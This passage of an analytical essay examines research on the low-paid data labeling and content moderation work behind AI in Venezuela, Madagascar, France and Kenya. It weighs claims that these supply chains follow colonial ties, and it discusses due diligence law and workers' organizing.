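Julián Posada, a Colombian sociologist at Yale, has made the strongest case that platforms profit from this dependence. His book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan. "Extractivism" usually refers to economies that dig up raw materials for export and leave little behind. Posada argues that platforms do something similar with people, by taking cheap labor from a population in crisis. Like Casilli, he traces this to coloniality. His view is not independent of Casilli's, since he described Casilli as his mentor in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*.

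Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) opens with María and Rogelio, a Venezuelan couple who returned from Colombia after losing their jobs in the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and earned 18 cents labeling street scenes on an old computer that the government had given out to schoolchildren. Soon both parents and both children were working, and in December 2020 they made $20 in one day. A few months later the best-paid tasks had disappeared, and the family could no longer reach the $5 a week that Hive required for a payout.

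Venezuelans also worked for Remotasks, which belongs to the American company Scale AI. From March 2020 to April 2021, Remotasks ran a special program for them with training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analyzed the company's records of hours and payments for everyone who took part. Many people who had started the work as a side job came to rely on it as their main income. The company capped the hours it would pay for and awarded bonuses by unclear criteria. Conditions got worse, participation dropped in 2021, and Remotasks then closed the program.

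These records support Posada's view that the platforms held nearly all the power, because they could change or withdraw the terms at will. The records fit less well with the idea of a captive workforce, since people left when conditions worsened, and María and Rogelio also started looking for other income. The platform could do without any particular worker, so it had little reason to keep workers dependent.

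"Extraction" also describes Venezuela better than Argentina, where many people used the platforms to get around their own government's currency controls. Posada's interviews cannot show this difference because they focus on one country in an extreme crisis. Colonial history cannot explain it either, because Spain ruled both countries, yet an Argentinian with a degree could usually still earn more in a local job than on a platform.

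### A step toward independence?

Some workers describe data work much more favorably. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 16 countries through the platform Toloka. More than a third were Venezuelan and about a quarter Brazilian. Of the 100, 73 agreed that the work had helped them become financially independent. Most said their families respected it. One was pleased that "I can buy myself things without having to ask anyone", and a housewife whose only income came from Toloka hoped it would one day make her independent.

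This is consistent with the findings on low pay. The respondents earned less than $10 a day on average, and nine in ten worked on Toloka only once or twice a week. Someone who earned $10 a day, two days a week, would make about $87 a month, close to the averages in the three-country study. That can give a person with no money of their own real freedom within the family, even if it would not pay the rent.

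The survey probably makes the work look better than it is. People who had found it useless would have left Toloka before the survey. The respondents also seem to have been mostly middle-class, since all of them had their own computer and knew English. Williams and colleagues say the sample is not representative.

They nevertheless describe the work as "digital colonialism", partly because some respondents did not want to collaborate with others. They compare this reluctance to the individualism that, according to the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, colonizers taught the people they ruled. The argument is weak, because most respondents wanted more contact with other workers, and several complained that Toloka made it difficult. French data workers were also the most isolated in the four-country study by Casilli and colleagues.

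### Development and regulation

Tubaro, Casilli and their co-authors also examined whether data work can help a country move into better-paid parts of the AI supply chain. They found little sign that it does. Brazilian workers did not earn enough to improve their social position, and Venezuelan engineers gained no career prospects from labeling images. This is good evidence about the workers but weaker evidence about national development, because the study did not follow people over several years or examine whether local AI companies benefited.

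Tubaro and colleagues propose ways to get workers' skills recognized in later jobs and to support their online groups. A certificate might help a Brazilian looking for formal employment, but it would be less help to a Venezuelan who already has an engineering degree and has no suitable job to apply for.

Tubaro and colleagues' main international proposal is due diligence law, which in some European countries requires large companies to check that their suppliers anywhere in the world respect labor law and human rights. They prefer this to relying only on laws that reclassify platform workers as employees, since people with employment contracts can also be badly off at the end of a long supply chain. They acknowledge that lawmakers did not write due diligence laws with technology companies in mind and might have to adapt them to cover small AI start-ups.

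Most Latin American data work goes to North America, a dependence that Casilli and colleagues call a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", and the captcha platforms that Venezuelans use are mostly Russian. The proposed European law would therefore apply to American companies only if it covered foreign firms that do business in Europe, and it would hardly affect the worst-paid tasks.

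## Do the supply chains from Africa follow colonial ties?

Some of them do. Madagascar was a French colony until 1960, and companies there now do data work for French AI start-ups. The pattern is weaker elsewhere in Africa. Small firms in Egypt work for clients in China and the Gulf. In Kenya, a former British colony, people review posts for American and Chinese social networks through contractors based in San Francisco and Paris.

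### From Paris to Antananarivo

DiPLab's researchers came to study Madagascar by tracing where French companies bought data work. While studying data workers in France in 2018 and 2019, they learned that many French technology companies also looked for workers in poorer, mostly French-speaking countries, according to *Where does AI come from?* by Tubaro and colleagues. In March 2021 the team began interviewing 30 founders and employees at 22 AI companies in Paris. Two of its members, Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet, wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that contractors in Madagascar did most of these companies' data work.

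The fieldwork in Madagascar started online and continued in the capital, Antananarivo. In their 2024 four-country paper, Casilli and colleagues report interviews with 147 workers and managers at ten companies, plus 296 questionnaires from workers. The 2025 supply-chain paper reports 215 interviews, 180 of them with workers, and 294 questionnaires. The later paper probably includes extra interviews, and the difference of two questionnaires is too small to affect the results.

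Researchers who follow French buyers to their suppliers are bound to find suppliers that serve France, so the Malagasy interviews can't show what share of the country's data work goes to France. The Paris interviews are better evidence because those companies could have bought data work anywhere and mostly chose Madagascar, though 22 companies in one city are a small sample.

### Who does the work in Madagascar?

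Few people in Madagascar do data work from home, because internet connections are expensive. Most data workers in the study worked for small and medium-sized computing companies, many with their own offices. These companies belong to an industry that has sold services such as call centers to foreign clients since the 1990s.

Of the workers who filled in the questionnaire, 68 percent were men, 87 percent were under 34 and 75 percent had at least some higher education. Many saw the job as a first step into formal employment after university. Most earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, and about half of their pay was a performance bonus.

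Le Ludec and Cornet call this pay tiny even by Malagasy standards, which seems too strong. According to the supply-chain paper, it was comparable to pay for other jobs in local outsourcing, and according to the four-country paper, most of these workers earned more than people in informal work. But the workers complained that Antananarivo was expensive, especially for families with children, and that they couldn't save.

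They also had little chance of promotion. French clients managed the work almost directly and appointed middle managers who looked after their interests. Team supervisors tended to be Malagasy and earned eight to ten times as much as the people they supervised, but foreigners held most of the management jobs above them. Workers could move sideways, for example from labeling to moderation, and most hoped to leave for a job that matched their training.

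Some companies were informal. A worker with a good reputation on an international marketplace platform would accept more tasks than one person could do and share them with relatives and friends in a living room or cybercafé. Formal companies also passed work to informal ones when they were short of staff.

### Shop cameras, and pay in rice

People on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched footage from "smart" cameras in some French retail chains and spotted suspected shoplifters. The cameras were supposed to alert security guards to suspects automatically. Tubaro and colleagues present this as an egregious case of impersonation. Other people in Madagascar transcribed newspaper articles, entered data for online shops or updated maps for military use.

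Tubaro and colleagues argue that impersonation requires a contractor who will keep quiet, which an anonymous crowd can't promise. This is plausible, but they also found impersonation in informal companies, and verification only in formal ones. Either informal companies, such as a group of friends working in a living room, can also be discreet, or some clients care less about secrecy than the argument implies.

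One Malagasy company paid its workers in rice and other food for doing tasks on a platform. A display at the entrance showed how much food they would get for each level of performance. Casilli told Democracy Now! that such practices were "very common", but then spoke of "at least one instance". Most of the workers in the survey reported monthly earnings in money, so this company was probably unusual.

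### Data workers in France

French companies also buy data work in France, mainly for tasks that require knowledge of the local language or culture. Most of the French workers surveyed were women, often with children. More than two-thirds used data work to supplement other income, usually from a salaried job. More than one in five lived below the poverty line, although the platforms advertised the work as a fun way to earn extra money.

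Many women had part-time jobs that paid too little, so they needed more data work than men did, but childcare left them less time to search for the best tasks. They were also less likely to have a technical degree or to know someone in the technology industry who could help them get a better job.

Casilli and colleagues see a common pattern across these countries, in which AI companies find cheap data workers among people with few alternatives. These people may be most of a country's graduates in Madagascar or Venezuela, and a smaller, mostly female group in France or Brazil. The pattern doesn't depend on which country once ruled which. A French worker below the poverty line is still much better off than most people in Antananarivo, and she has access to better-paid tasks.

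### The map and the "Digital Monroe Doctrine"

Casilli and colleagues combine their results with earlier research in a world map of data work. One route runs from the Philippines and India to Europe and the United States. Another runs from Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Senegal to Europe through Morocco and Tunisia, where many intermediaries have their offices. This second route also branches from Africa to the Gulf and China. A third runs from Latin America to the United States, with a branch to Europe.

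The map's arrows don't represent measured numbers of tasks, workers or payments, so the map doesn't show whether the flow to China is very small or nearly as large as the flow to Europe.

The researchers see traces of empire in several of these routes, since Britain ruled India and the United States ruled the Philippines. They make their strongest claim about French-speaking Africa, where they find a "one-to-one replication of age-old colonial models". They don't extend this claim to the whole world, and they consider historical legacies and present-day influences "equally important".

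Latin America's data supply chains don't simply follow colonial ties. Spain and Portugal ruled most of the region, but most of its data work goes to North America. The term "Digital Monroe Doctrine" refers to President James Monroe's 1823 warning to European powers not to colonize any more of the Americas. Later US governments used the doctrine to justify intervening there themselves.

The evidence that Latin America's reliance on American clients has a political cause is thin. American companies dominate the AI industry and buy data work on several continents, so one would expect them to be Latin America's main customers even without the Monroe Doctrine. To show a political cause, researchers would have to find that Latin America depends on American clients more than the size of the American market would predict. The theory may also be impossible to disprove if it treats work for a former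 ruler as a colonial legacy and work for any other powerful country as a new form of dependence.

### Language, wages or empire?

French companies might have chosen Madagascar simply because wages are low and educated people speak French. Only 26 percent of the population speaks it, but most workers in the data companies do, having learned it at school, online or in French cultural institutes. Le Ludec and Cornet point out that France originally promoted its language overseas to extend imperial power. They borrow the term "colonial recall" from the researcher Jan Padios, who uses it for former colonies that sell business services to the countries that ruled them.

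Workers can do tasks such as spotting shoplifters without knowing French. A shared language probably matters more to the managers in Paris, who have to explain the job, correct mistakes and deal with the contractor every day.

The best evidence for a specifically French connection is ownership. Madagascar set up tax-free zones in 1989 to attract textile manufacturers, and French digital publishing companies began to open branches there soon afterwards. Of the 48 companies offering digital services in these zones when Le Ludec and Cornet wrote, 26 were French-owned and only nine were Malagasy-owned. Cheap French-speaking workers should also attract Belgian, Swiss and Canadian companies, so language and wages alone don't easily explain such a large French share. But the figure covers all digital services, not just data work for AI, and an independent Malagasy government created the tax exemptions.

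The Democratic Republic of the Congo would be a useful comparison because it is poor and uses French but was a Belgian colony. If French AI companies preferred Madagascar after allowing for differences in internet access and security, colonial ties would look more important than language.

The findings also weaken Casilli's 2017 argument that France bought too little online labor to suggest neocolonialism. His figures came from platforms, so they would not have included a direct contract between a Paris start-up and a company in Antananarivo. Two of the signs of neocolonialism he listed, a colonial language and Western ways of organizing work, resemble what his team later found in Madagascar.

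Egypt fits the colonial pattern poorly. Britain dominated the country for decades, but the data companies the researchers visited served clients in China and the Gulf. Arabic may help with Gulf clients, but hardly with Chinese ones. One company owner said workers in a Cairo suburb checked feeds from Chinese face recognition cameras. This evidence is limited too, because the team interviewed managers at only three Egyptian companies.

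Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, provide broader evidence that does not rely on Casilli's fieldwork. Working with the African Content Moderators Union, they identified 17 companies, ten of which had active operations, spread over 43 African countries. Six of the 17 were headquartered in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Their clients were mostly North American and European, but the researchers had client information for only seven companies. The study's employee counts are unreliable, since it lists more than three million workers for one outsourcing company.

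This supports Casilli's general claim that data work flows from poorer to richer countries, but it doesn't show that each country works mainly for its former ruler. Pidoux and colleagues mention France and Madagascar as a colonial relationship, but they take the example from earlier research.

### Why contracts did not end precarity

In their 2025 supply-chain paper, Tubaro and colleagues attribute bad conditions mainly to outsourcing, which leaves data workers with no claim on the lead firm's money. They apply this explanation to home workers in France and Venezuela and to employees in Madagascar. They add that some workers' lives are made more stable by "embedded" relationships, which are long-term and based on trust between client and contractor. Madagascar has such relationships even though it is far from its clients, while most French home workers have none despite being close to theirs.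 Venezuelan workers are usually distant from their clients and replaceable.

This explains well why data work pays badly in such different places. Colonial ties can then help explain why French companies went to Madagascar for it. But the study doesn't compare outsourced workers with AI companies' own employees doing the same tasks, so it can't establish how much of the disadvantage comes from outsourcing. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that case studies are not well suited to testing causes.

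Employment contracts did help workers in Madagascar, who got a computer, an internet connection, training, colleagues and steadier pay than a marketplace platform would have given them. But their employers were small companies with little money of their own. When foreign demand fell or a client paid late, workers bore part of the cost through short contracts and delayed wages, and their pay did not keep up with inflation. Le Ludec and Cornet describe most formal employees as permanent, so short contracts may have been less widespread than the later paper implies.

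Contracts from Kenya show how little an employer can promise in writing. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The law can protect people outside Europe if their employer moves personal data into or out of the EU. Four of the workers got their contracts from Sama, based in San Francisco, or Teleperformance, based in Paris.

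Teleperformance hired one of these workers as a "Swahili customer representative" and said the job was translation, but it was content moderation. A Sama worker's contract was renewed for a year twice, then for one week, then for three months. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 percent of gross pay for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama's nondisclosure agreements covered information about its employees and operations, lasted five years after the job ended, and allowed the company to seek court orders against workers. Five volunteers cannot represent the industry, but the documents are the companies' own, so they are better evidence than workers' memories.

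### What due diligence laws would cover

Tubaro and colleagues favor due diligence laws, which make the lead firm responsible, because the company that signs the contract often has little money or power. France passed such a law in 2017, but it covered only companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries, so a typical AI start-up was far too small.

The European Union has since narrowed its own version. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* explains that, under changes in force since March 18, 2026, the main rules apply to EU companies with 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover, and to foreign companies with 1.5 billion euros in turnover within the EU, regardless of workforce size. Member states have until July 26, 2028, to write the directive into national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre,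 and companies' duties begin on July 26, 2029, according to HSF Kramer.

The directive will therefore probably apply to Google and Meta but not to most of the Paris start-ups that buy data work in Madagascar. It might affect some of them indirectly, because a retail chain large enough to be covered could have to ask how its camera supplier detects shoplifters. But as of December 2026, no data worker can yet rely on the European rules.

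### Organizing in Kenya

Kenyan data workers have organized without waiting for European law. Many of them are content moderators, who review violent, sexual or hateful material. Casilli counts them as data workers because their decisions also teach AI systems what to leave out, which he calls "machine unlearning". People who label images for surgical software or self-driving cars may also have to look at open wounds or fatal crashes.

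In the interview *Behind every algorithm*, Casilli attributes the strength of the Kenyan movement to the country's union tradition, relatively progressive constitution and active civil society. He adds that many of the workers are migrants from countries such as Ethiopia, Nigeria and Somalia, and that they have joined these wider networks.

Shared offices must also have helped. More than half of the workers Pidoux and colleagues surveyed worked only on site, where, unlike home workers, they could get to know each other. But data workers in Madagascar share offices too, and Le Ludec and Cornet found weak unions there. The contrast supports Casilli's view that national institutions matter.

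The African Content Moderators Union formed in 2023 after disputes at Sama in Nairobi, the subject of a documentary by Mathenge in *Data Workers Organizing*. Five of the union's officers co-wrote the survey, which drew 81 responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 86 percent reported high emotional stress and 83 percent feared reprisals if they spoke up. Almost three-quarters earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. The union distributed the questionnaire through its own network, and 67 of the respondents were unemployed, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

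The most common contract length in the survey was six to twelve months, and more than a fifth of respondents had contracts for over a year. These are longer than the one to three months that Casilli gives for data workers who have a contract at all.

A visiting German workers' council inspired another group, the Data Labelers Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute that publicly naming companies such as Meta works better than the law, because these companies dislike bad publicity. Sama's record partly supports her claim. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the research project Fairwork first found that Sama met none of its standards for fair work. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but its score later dropped to three.

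Workers have less influence over a company that can leave. Tighanimine and colleagues cite reporting that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning or paying its workers. The Kenyan government also wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that this has led it to side with Meta. That commentary is about a hate speech case, not a labor case. Kinyua claims that a 2024 law lets workers sue only the outsourcing company, not the technology company that hired it.

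Former moderators are still trying to hold Meta responsible. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports on a suit against Meta and Sama for about $28 million. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the central legal issue as whether Meta can avoid responsibility for moderators because it never formally employed them. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, called for compensation and stricter rules for outsourcing companies.

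Some of the workers describe the industry in colonial terms. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Angela, a speaker at a Data Labelers Association event in Nairobi, compared technology companies to the British company that had once run Kenya. She called Apple, Meta and Gemini, Google's AI model, "the British imperialist companies of today". None of them is British, so her comparison is little evidence that the supply chains follow colonial ties. She was complaining that Kenyans again work at the bottom of a foreign company's operation, which is closer to what Casilli means by coloniality.
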